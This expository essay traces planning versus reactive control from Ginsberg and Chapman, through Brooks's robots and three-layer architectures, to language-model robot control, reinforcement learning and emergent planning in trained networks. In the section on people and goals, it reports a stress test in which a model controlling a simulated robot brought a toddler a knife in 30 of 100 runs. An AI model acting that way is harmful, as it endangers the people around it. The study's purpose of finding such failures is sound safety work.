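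Ginsberg also doubted that a robot could handle the baby with stored reactions. If the baby kept moving the first block while he fetched the second, he might try carrying both at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice would depend on many details, including whose baby it was. The patent *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method* gives a stricter version of the problem, in which the robot may not touch the baby or keep anything out of the baby's reach. These rules exclude locking the baby in the bathroom, along with much of the common sense Ginsberg was asking about.

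He classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that sometimes produces a poor move, and accepted this as reasonable for a video game. He objected to using such a design where an agent could do better by thinking longer.

### Fruitcake with 152 gates

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered that the counting argument applies to any arbitrary computation. It would also show that vision is impossible, since the circuitry needed would grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure that a system can exploit, and Chapman expected the relation between what an agent perceives and what it should do to have such structure too. Ginsberg had noticed part of this problem himself, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He defended planning by appealing to the predictability of the world and to people's evident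 ability to figure out what to do.

Chapman then spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. If the stack spells "fruitcake", the copy will too. Blockhead has visual markers like Pengi's and a circuit of 152 gates.

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the block resting on the table, and then moves it right as far as it can. The marker is now at the bottom of the rightmost stack, the one to copy.
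2. It finds another block with the same label and marks that.
3. It looks for the top of the pile containing this block. If anything is on the block, it moves the top item to the table and looks again.
4. Once the block is clear, it moves the block onto the copy, or onto the table if this is the first one.
5. It moves the marker on the original stack up by one block. If there is nothing there, the copy is complete. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

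Chapman showed Blockhead working with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 possible arrangements. It handles every arrangement correctly because it ignores nearly all the differences between them. To dig out a block, it only has to detect that something is on top, not identify it. Its markers also track its progress, so it can respond differently to the same scene at different times. Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan does not allow for this, because it makes the action depend only on the current sensor readings.

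Blockhead shows that a task with a huge number of situations does not necessarily need a huge circuit. But its 152 gates do not include the visual system, which read the blocks' positions and labels directly from the simulation. Ginsberg could have objected to this, as he had to Nilsson's sensors. Chapman had a better defence than Nilsson because none of his visual operations identified which block to move next. He also cited evidence that human vision has similar operations, except for reading labels in a single step.

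Stacking blocks also has a short solution, which Chapman knew before he designed the circuit. Blockhead is little help with the baby, or with chess, where moving one piece by a square can change the best move. Chapman admitted that Pengi was specific to its game, did not improve with practice and could not handle some kinds of novelty. He agreed that many tasks require plans, but thought that joining a classical planner to a reactive system would combine the worst features of both. He was probably too pessimistic, since Phoenix, the firefighting program that Vera and Simon discussed, joined planning to reflexes with some success.

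### Small, fast or reliable

Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) described his method as using more memory to save time, by storing reactions for whole classes of situations. He did not insist on storing everything. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguished systems that specify an action for every situation from those that mainly store the results of earlier planning for some situations. Ginsberg had never denied that a robot could prepare for all reasonably likely situations.

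In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) thought that the exchange had not settled the question formally, and proved a more precise result. They considered planning problems like those of STRIPS and asked for a universal plan that reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable, and whose size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They showed that no method can provide such a plan for all such problems unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problem, has only a few distinct levels, which complexity theorists widely believe is not the case.

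Their proof turned a standard logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies every condition on a list. All puzzles with n variables share the same actions and goal, and differ only in their starting state. A small, fast universal plan would therefore solve every puzzle of that size quickly, which would collapse the hierarchy.

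A universal plan can easily be small or fast without being both. An enormous decision tree can respond quickly in every situation. A compact planner can find the shortest plan, take the first step, discard the rest and start again, but it may compute for a very long time before each step. Jonsson and colleagues also found a difficult but restricted class of problems for which small, fast universal plans exist if they can make random choices. When they compared a planner of this kind with a conventional one, neither was consistently faster.

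They also identified a danger in deciding afresh at every step. Suppose a robot has to ring a bell, and there is an irrelevant lamp nearby. When the lamp is on, the robot's planner produces a plan to switch it off and then ring the bell. When the lamp is off, the plan is to switch it on first. Either plan would work, but a robot that takes only the first step before planning again will switch the lamp on and off forever. Insisting on the shortest plan prevents this, and so would the kind of commitment Bratman described. Pengi has a little protection because its markers tend to stay where they are, which Agre called a small degree of inertia.

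Ginsberg was right that storing a response for every situation cannot work as a general method, and the later proof strengthened his case. But as Chapman pointed out, the number of situations does not determine how large a circuit a particular task requires. Neither offered a way to tell in advance which tasks have a compact policy, or a general way to find one. Agre and Chapman found theirs by studying the game and wiring the circuit by hand, whereas later researchers had programs learn policies from experience.

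## How robotics took up the criticism

In the mid-1980s, most researchers still designed robots much as Shakey's builders had, with separate systems for sensing, planning and carrying out the plan. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes two problems with this design. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and when a step had an unexpected result, the robot carried on with later steps that no longer made sense. Gat, who built robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calls this "running researcher syndrome" because somebody had to chase the robot and press its emergency stop button.

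Rodney Brooks built robots with no central planner. Other researchers later brought the planner back, but designed their robots so they could act without waiting for it.

### Brooks's layers

Brooks set out his design in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). Each layer links sensing to movement and handles one kind of activity, such as avoiding obstacles. A higher layer can override a lower one by suppressing its output, which Brooks called subsuming it. The lower layer keeps running while this happens. Each layer contains several finite-state machines, simple programs that switch among a few states and send signals to one another along wires.

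His first robot of this kind had three layers. Suppose it is standing in a corridor.

1. With only the bottom layer switched on, the robot keeps away from things. Its sonar measures the distance to whatever is nearby. One module treats each object as a push in the opposite direction, adds up the pushes and moves the robot accordingly. Another stops the robot if something is directly ahead. If nothing is near, the robot stays where it is.
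2. The second layer makes it wander. Every ten seconds or so, it picks a new heading at random, adjusts this for the pushes that the bottom layer has calculated, and sends the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's own command. The robot now ambles along the corridor and curves around a chair.
3. The third layer looks for open space in the distance and replaces the random heading with one that leads there. The second layer still adjusts the heading for obstacles.
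4. Somebody steps out in front. The bottom layer stops the robot and turns it away. The third layer had not predicted this, but it tracks how far the robot has moved and in which direction, so it sends a corrected heading.

In the 1985 version of *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks demonstrated the design on a detailed simulation. By the time the journal version appeared in March 1986, he had used the design to drive a real robot around the laboratory.

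The original scheme allowed for plans. Brooks (2021) lists eight levels of competence in slides titled *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, and the seventh is to make and carry out plans that change the world. Gat points out that the 1986 paper presented subsumption as compatible with the older approach. But the layers Brooks built contained no plans, and he soon argued that robots could do without them.

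### Using the world in place of a model

Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. He argued that a stored model can go out of date, but a robot that looks often enough can find out where a chair is when it needs to know.

His student Jonathan Connell took the idea furthest with Herbert, a robot that searched offices for empty soda cans and brought them back. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how Herbert picked up a can. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so the arm only had to bring the fingers to either side of the can. No part of the program sent the hand a signal to grasp. If a person put a can between the fingers, Herbert grasped it and pulled back its arm, just as if it had found the can itself.

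Critics accused Brooks of banning all internal representation. The historical survey *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his reply that he allowed partial models of the world but rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine. Herbert had a goal in the sense that its behaviour tended to bring cans back from many starting points, but it had no internal sentence describing that result, as Shakey had for its goals.

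Brooks also thought observers supplied much of the apparent purpose. The blog post *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013) quotes a 1991 passage in which he writes that such a robot is "a collection of competing behaviors" and that only the observer imputes central control to it. Suchman had made a similar claim about how people see purposes in each other. Herbert is a clearer case than a person, because anyone could inspect its program and confirm that nothing in it represented the task as a whole. But an observer who said Herbert was collecting cans would have been right, since Connell had designed the behaviours to produce that result.

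### Where subsumption stalled

Robots with subsumption were very good at moving around without hitting things. Gat recalls them "zipping around the lab" while robots with planners were still computing what to do. Brooks later co-founded iRobot, whose early Roomba vacuum cleaners covered a floor without a map by spiralling, following walls and bouncing off furniture.

Fetching things was harder. Gat found no record of Herbert flawlessly completing a whole retrieval, and by 1998 no other robot using subsumption had matched its abilities. He quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried the method and found that upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so even a small change to a lower layer could mean redesigning all the layers above it.

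Hartley also found that very similar states of the world could require different actions. A robot holding a can beside a table may have just picked the can up or may be about to put it down, and the scene looks the same either way. Herbert did not have this problem because it only did one thing with a can, but a robot with more varied work needs some record of what it has been doing.

Sensors caused further trouble because a smooth wall can reflect sonar away from the robot, so that the robot stops detecting it. A robot with no memory may then drive into the wall. Remembering the wall for a few seconds would prevent this, and Gat concluded that robots should store such facts but let them expire quickly.

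In 1989 Gat and colleagues built Tooth, a robot 30 centimetres long that picked up styrofoam cups and carried them to a light bulb. It had two processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Like Herbert, Tooth had layers, but its higher layers gave the lower ones advice instead of overriding them. It ran dozens of trials without failing, though Gat grants that Herbert had attempted a much more ambitious task. Still, Tooth's reliability suggests that some of Herbert's trouble came from the way subsumption combined layers, rather than from the lack of a plan.

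Tooth had one serious drawback, which was that nobody could give it a different task without rewriting its program.

### How much came from Suchman

Brooks seems to have arrived at his design separately. His first version is dated September 1985, the year of Suchman's thesis and two years before her book. The catalogue entry for his 1986 paper, *A robust layered control system for a mobile robot*, lists references including a report on Shakey, Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* and a chapter from a book on animal behaviour, but does not list Suchman, Agre or Chapman. Such lists are sometimes incomplete, but Brooks's argument also has a different source from Suchman's. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, claimed that the architecture of computers had shaped how researchers thought about thinking, and contrasted it with biological intelligence, while Suchman had reasoned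 from conversations and instructions.

The vocabulary did spread. By 1990 Brooks's keywords included "situated activity," a phrase Agre and Chapman used. He probably got it from them, since all three worked in the same laboratory, and Agre and Chapman had learned a good deal from Suchman. Her influence on Brooks therefore looks indirect and late, and it affected how he described his robots more than how he built them.

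The people who restored the planner acknowledged her more directly.

### Three layers

James Firby, a doctoral student at Yale, proposed reactive action packages. A package contains a task, a test of whether the task is done, and several methods, each suited to different circumstances. For "pick up the box", one method might use a single gripper and another both arms. The program chooses a method that suits the current situation, runs it and applies the test. If the box is still on the floor, the program chooses again.

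According to Gat, Firby's 1989 thesis also contains the earliest description of a three-layer architecture. At least three groups, including Gat's, built robots with similar architectures at about the same time. Gat distinguishes the layers by what each one stores. The table uses his names for them and adds the example of a robot looking for a cup.

| Layer | Work | What it stores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
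| Controller | Runs fast loops that link sensors to motors | As little as possible | Follows the corridor wall and keeps clear of people |
| Sequencer | Chooses which loop to run and responds to failures | What has happened so far | Finds the kitchen door shut and tries the other one |
| Deliberator | Does slow computation, such as planning | Predictions | Works out which rooms to search and in what order |

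The controller, sequencer and deliberator all run at once, so the robot can keep avoiding people while the deliberator is computing. Gat wanted the controller's programs to "fail cognizantly", meaning they should detect their own failures even if they cannot prevent them. The sequencer can then try something else.

Gat decided against using one of Schoppers's universal plans for the middle layer because a robot often cannot tell which situation it is in, and because such a plan ignores what the robot has already tried. He preferred a method "motivated by human instruction following", citing Suchman's book and Agre's work as evidence that people can follow very brief instructions whatever happens along the way.

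Gat owed this observation to Suchman, but he used it for a purpose she might have doubted. He wanted a programming language for encoding the knowledge that instructions contain, including what to do when things go wrong. Suchman had argued that people cope with brief instructions by using judgement that nobody can write out in full. A sequencer can detect an empty gripper if a programmer has specified which sensor readings indicate one, but it will miss failures that no one anticipated. It is still a great improvement on a robot that cannot detect failures at all, and Gat never claimed to have reproduced human judgement.

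The groups also disagreed about which layer should be in charge. In one arrangement, the deliberator produced a plan and the sequencer executed it. In Gat's system, ATLANTIS, the sequencer controlled when the planner ran and how its output was used. A plan in ATLANTIS was therefore closer to a resource than to a program, though the sequencer used it according to rules that Gat's team had written.

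### Planning again at every step

Shakey's designers had considered replanning after each action but decided it would take too much computation. Control engineers adopted much the same idea in the 1970s for oil refineries and chemical plants, where conditions change slowly enough for a computer to keep up. They called it receding-horizon control or model predictive control. As computers got faster, it spread to robots. In the late 2010s, an MIT robot called Cheetah 3 planned the forces on its feet up to half a second ahead and replanned them tens of times a second.

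The controller measures the present state, x₀, and uses a world model to predict the states x₁, x₂ and so on that would follow from a series of N actions. It then looks for the actions u₀ to u_{N−1} that make this total as small as possible:

c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V(x_N)

The cost of each step, c, might combine energy used, distance from the destination and closeness to obstacles. V estimates the cost of what remains after the last step. The robot performs only u₀, then measures again and solves the problem again, so the horizon moves forward with each step.

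Suppose a robot moves one metre at a time down a corridor and plans four moves ahead.

| What it senses | Its plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The corridor is clear | Forward, forward, forward, forward | Forward |
| Somebody is standing three metres ahead | Forward, left, forward, forward | Forward |
| The person has gone | Forward, forward, forward, forward | Forward |

The robot planned to step left but never did. Its second plan was good when the robot made it, but carrying it out would have been foolish.

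Suchman's distinction between a program and a resource is an awkward fit for a robot that replans after every step. The robot executes the first step exactly, without interpreting it, so for a fraction of a second the plan is a program. The remaining steps are there to make sure that the first one leads somewhere useful, and the robot never has to carry them out. It discards them and computes new ones, whereas Suchman's canoeist holds on to her plan to keep left and works out in the rapids what "left" now requires. Many controllers start each search from the previous plan, shifted along by one step, so the old plan has some influence on the new one.

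The controller as a whole is a policy. It is flexible because it keeps measuring and recalculating, and consistent because engineers choose a cost function that stays the same throughout. It therefore answers Suchman's complaint that plans cannot anticipate circumstances, but only for circumstances its model can describe. If the model does not include wet floors, planning fifty times a second will not help the robot walk more carefully on them.

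A short horizon causes its own mistakes. A robot that plans four metres ahead may drive into a dead end and stay there if its destination lies beyond the far wall, because every four-metre plan for backing out ends farther from the destination. A good estimate V prevents this by measuring distance along open routes. Engineers often get such an estimate by running a slower planner on a map, which makes the system layered again.

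### Models that reason and models that move

Current robots often divide the work between two neural networks. One reasons in words about what to do next. The other is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the boom in vision-language-action models to RT-2, a language model that Google trained to generate robot actions directly and announced in July 2023.

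Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains how Google DeepMind combines a reasoning model with a movement model. The reasoning model observes the room, works out the steps, directs the movement model to carry them out and tracks progress until the task is done. It can also correct steps that fail. Together, the models handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. According to Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, the reasoning model can also use other tools, such as web search and any function that a developer supplies.

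This resembles the three-layer design, with the reasoning model as deliberator and sequencer and the movement model as controller. The main difference is that Gat's sequencer selected a routine by name and filled in its settings, while a movement model can take an instruction such as "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". It then has to find the can, the bin and the shelf in the camera image. DeepMind's robots therefore use plans partly as Agre and Chapman had suggested, the way a person uses directions from a friend.

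In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a more dexterous and reliable movement model. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial of the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. The reasoning model managed the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The trial was a proof of concept with one kind of part, and one failure in 25 attempts would be a nuisance on a busy line.

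DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the results. Compared with an earlier model, the success rate rose from 0 to 93 per cent for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 per cent for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

General-purpose language models can also control robots without a specialised movement model. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes for each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude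 Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A language model can easily work out which piano keys to press, and the keys stay where they are, whereas a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

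Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a trained controller. Speed is one reason to keep the model separate from the controller. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models take a long time between commands, and Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, stress that a robot has to time its reasoning to the physical world. Gat had separated the deliberator from the controller for the same reason.

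Experiments on a simulation platform called RoboColiseum show how much these systems depend on sensing and memory. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that when researchers stopped giving a model information about how far its movements had missed their targets, its success rate fell from 90 to 80 per cent and it needed an average of 35.6 decisions instead of 16.7. In a separate test with four arrangements of blocks, the full system put the block in the box every time. Without a record of its previous actions, it succeeded in only two arrangements. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Four arrangements are very few, but Hartley had found the same weakness in robots without memory.

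Brooks has been sceptical of the approach. The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him as saying, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." In the RoboColiseum tests, a specialised policy beat all four language models at jobs like opening doors and pouring. However, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that newer language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every system designed for robots. These models also process images, so their success may owe little to language as such. Brooks was right that hands are a hard problem, but what a model learns from text now seems likely to be relevant to using them.

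### People, and goals from outside

Constant sensing and revisable plans are now standard in robotics, but the field has taken much less from the social side of Suchman's argument. In the second edition of her book, she complained that the environment of Brooks's "situated" robots was mainly physical, with little place for social life. The bottom layer of his first robot treated a person in the corridor like any other source of sonar echoes. Gat borrowed the idea of following instructions but left out the person who gives them and could explain what they meant.

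Robots that use language have begun to change this. DeepMind's reasoning model can talk with people, and Parada describes a new benchmark that measures whether it asks for human help when it is uncertain. The photocopier in Suchman's study could do neither. But behaving well towards people also requires recognising what is going on. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the same everyday situations as written descriptions and as a simulated robot's surroundings. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often misread the scene, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the figure is a poor guide to how often such things would happen in a home. The results suggest, however, that a model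 can know that toddlers should not have knives and still fail to apply this knowledge when controlling a robot.

Robotics has taken up even less of Suchman's claim that people often discover their goals while acting. Robots do form intermediate goals as they go, such as moving a chair that is blocking a door, but somebody else sets the task. Gat considered it a defect that Tooth had to be reprogrammed for each new task, and most later work has tried to make robots easier to instruct. There is not much demand for robots that discover their own goals. Owners would probably return a household robot that set out to tidy the shelves but left the sofa in the hall because it preferred the room that way.

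## What reinforcement learning kept and what it left out

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The result is a policy that the agent uses to choose afresh at each step, as the critics of planning had wanted. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) placed such learners close to Pengi and Brooks's robots, because a policy selects an action at once instead of searching through possible plans.

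The mathematician Richard Bellman studied policies for control problems in the 1950s, before this dispute began, so reinforcement learning researchers did not need Suchman or Agre for the idea. They did borrow Agre and Chapman's way of representing what the agent sees.

### Four squares along a corridor

Suppose an agent has six time steps to reach the fourth square along a corridor and must stop there. The corridor continues past that square, and the agent cannot go back. Each attempt to move forward works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent stays where it is.

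An agent with a fixed sequence of moves must decide in advance how many to make. If it makes four, all of them must work, and the chance of that is 0.9⁴, or 65.6 per cent. A fifth move would make up for one failure but overshoot if nothing failed. The chance that exactly four out of five moves work is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 32.8 per cent. With six moves, the chance that exactly four work falls to 9.8 per cent. Four moves is therefore the best fixed sequence.

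The agent now follows a policy of moving if it is short of the fourth square and stopping if it is on that square. It succeeds if it reaches the square by the sixth step.

| Reaches the square on | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | All four moves work | 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 |
| Step 5 | One of the first four moves fails, then the fifth works | 4 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.2624 |
| Step 6 | Two of the first five moves fail, then the sixth works | 10 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1² = 0.0656 |

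These add up to 98.4 per cent. The policy does better because the agent checks which square it is in before each move. An agent that could not tell the squares apart would gain nothing from the policy. The example counts against executing a plan blindly, but not against every use of plans. PLANEX, which repeated failed steps, would have matched the policy here.

### The Bellman equation

In the corridor anyone can guess the best policy. In harder cases researchers find it with an equation named after Bellman:

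V(s) = maxₐ ( R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) )

| Term | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| V(s) | The value of situation s, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible | 1 on the fourth square, 0 beyond it |
| maxₐ | Take the action a that makes the rest of the formula largest | Move or stop |
| R(s, a) | The immediate reward for taking action a in situation s | 1 for stopping on the fourth square, 0 for anything else |
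| γ | A discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less | 0.95, say, so that a reward three steps away counts for 0.95³, or about 0.86 |
| P(s, a, s′) | The chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′ | 0.9 for the next square and 0.1 for the same one, if the agent moves |
| Σ | Add up the values of all the situations that might come next, each multiplied by its chance | Two possible squares |

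The value of each square depends on the values of the squares that can follow it, so we have to solve the equation for all of them together. Without the six-step limit, the values are 0.80 at the start, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.94 on the next three squares, and 1 on the fourth. On the third square, stopping earns nothing and moving is worth 0.95 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.94), or 0.94, so the agent moves. On the fourth, it stops, because stopping earns 1 and moving is worth only 0.095.

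An agent with these values needs to look only one step ahead, because computing the next square's value already took account of everything beyond it.

A designer who knows P can compute them before the agent does anything. Otherwise the agent can learn from experience, without knowing P. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the reward that will follow from each action in each situation. After every step, it moves that estimate a little towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its highest estimate for the new situation. Researchers call such agents model-free because they have no component that predicts what their actions will lead to.

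### What the learners took from Pengi

Pengi could not learn, and Chapman suggested that learning from practice might cure its main weaknesses. Whitehead and Ballard started from learning systems, which could improve with practice but had so far managed only simple tasks, such as balancing a pole. One obstacle was the number of possible situations. They cited Ginsberg's point that the number of ways to arrange n blocks grows like n!. They gave the total for 20 blocks as over forty billion, which understates the problem, since 20! is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

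To keep the number of situations down, they used deictic representation, in which the agent registers only the few objects that matter to its task. They took the idea from Agre and Chapman, whom they credited.

Combining this with learning was hard. An agent that ignores most of its surroundings may see no difference between two situations that call for different actions, which Whitehead and Ballard called perceptual aliasing. If the agent in the corridor registers only that the square in front is free, every square looks the same and it cannot learn to stop on the fourth. The agent also averages its good and bad experiences of situations it cannot tell apart, which corrupts its learning. It therefore has to learn where to look as well as what to do, and it cannot easily learn either without the other. Whitehead and Ballard wrote a program that learned both, starting with the easiest cases,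 but only for a simple task with blocks in a world where actions never fail.

Chapman and the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling published another approach in the same year, also using role-based inputs like Pengi's. Their algorithm began by treating all situations alike, and divided them only when the rewards it had collected showed that some feature of the input made a difference. It therefore learned the kind of distinctions that Pengi's designers had built in by hand.

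### Chess without search

Later researchers mostly used neural networks for this. A network has a fixed number of adjustable parameters and gives an answer for any input, including inputs that never came up in training. It can replace a table far too large to write down, if what it learned from some situations carries over to others.

Chess is a demanding test of this, because small changes on the board can change the best move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games that people had played online. They used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates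 from the board alone. To play, the network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without running through the opponent's replies.

The network's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, was 2895 in fast online games against people but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Fewer than 2 per cent of those puzzles had starting positions that appeared in the training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

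This largely answers the objection that storing a response for every situation would take an impossible amount of space. Ginsberg also objected to using such designs where an agent could do better by thinking longer. That objection holds up better, because thinking longer does help in chess. Stockfish, allowed a twentieth of a second for each legal move, was about 400 points stronger than the network in the team's own tournament. The network's skill also came from Stockfish's searches, so much of the planning had taken place before the game.

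In a position with several ways to win, the network gave them all about the same score. It had no record of its earlier moves, so it might start on one way of winning and switch to another at the next move, and some games it should have won ended in draws or even losses. Critics of planning might have expected to find this weakness in a planner. Jonsson and colleagues had described the same danger with their robot that switches a lamp on and off forever. Ruoss and colleagues got round it by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves once the game was nearly certain to be won, so their player still used some search when it played people.

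Chess networks that play without search have since become stronger and need much less computation. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built a network that chooses each move in a single evaluation. It beat the 2024 network by 75 points with less than a fiftieth of the computation. It had learned from games that a searching program played against itself. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, then trained it further by reinforcement learning without search, which raised its puzzle score from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent and kept its playing strength the same or improved it slightly. They also object to calling such networks grandmasters, as Ruoss and colleagues had done, because the ratings come from fast online games and nobody has tested the networks at the slower pace of serious tournaments.

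Search still adds a lot. When Monroe and colleagues put their network into Leela Chess Zero, an engine that searches, Leela gained over 100 points and beat Stockfish in several tournaments. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a system that plays at 1,658 using its policy alone and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

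### Plans that nobody programmed

An agent without a search program may still look ahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess network that used no tree of possible continuations but was trained to predict both its next move and how the game would continue. Its rating was 653 points higher than that of a similar network trained to predict only the next move.

The designers in that case had asked for predictions, but researchers have also found plans in networks whose designers didn't build in planning. The most thorough work is on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

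Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had noticed that such networks solved more puzzles when given extra time before the first move, which suggested planning but did not establish it. Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They looked for each of these three abilities in the network in turn.

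1. They trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity at each square of the grid. From this activity a classifier could predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. It did so far better than a classifier that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.
2. They watched the routes develop. The network extended them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes it laid out a short route that a wall made impossible and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate.
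3. They changed the routes. In puzzles with a short way and a long way round, they altered the activity so that it represented the long one. If the internal routes guided the agent, it should now go the long way.

It usually did. The table compares how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after changes to the network's last layer and after random changes of similar size.

| What the researchers redirected | Altered towards the long route | Random alteration |
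|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Altering the boxes' paths in the first layer worked less well, succeeding 56.2 per cent of the time against 31.5 per cent for random alterations. The evidence is still strong, because it shows that the routes affect what the agent does rather than merely correlate with it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain connections encode how each push moves a box and lengthen a route one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so an alternative can develop.

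These routes are plans because they represent steps that would lead to some end. They differ from the plans STRIPS made because the network keeps revising them as it acts. They also show that we can't tell whether a trained agent plans by checking whether its designers gave it a planner. Agre and Chapman could be sure that Pengi contained no plans because they had wired every gate. However, Sokoban suits this kind of network, which processes the grid square by square and repeats its computation several times before each move. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a version of Pac-Man and in a network of another design, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

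A plan inside a network does not always decide what the network does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela's network represents future moves along a good line of play, and that these affect its choice of the next move. They did not test whether it compares several lines. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined 8,648 puzzles in which the same network ranked the winning move first partway through its computation, but later layers replaced it. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When its preference for safe positions was weakened, it found the winning move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. Suchman had argued that plans do not control action because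 they leave so much open, but in these puzzles the plan was definite enough and the network's preference for safety outweighed it.

### Agents that must contain a world model

Brooks had said that the world is its own best model, and model-free learning seemed to bear him out. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this has a limit. Any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals, each requiring several steps, must contain a world model, whether or not anybody gave it one. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

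- The world has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the chances that govern what each action leads to never change.
- The agent has at least two actions, sees the complete state of the world, and never chooses at random.
- Someone can give the agent any goal made up of at most n subgoals in order, such as "reach A, then B", or a choice between several such sequences.
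- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have.

Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch what it does can then work out P, the chance that an action leads to a given state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.9, as in the corridor, and the agent always has at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance of success. The estimate of P is off by at most 0.045 if the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, and by at most 0.014 if it can handle goals with 1,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, and so must one that fails less often.

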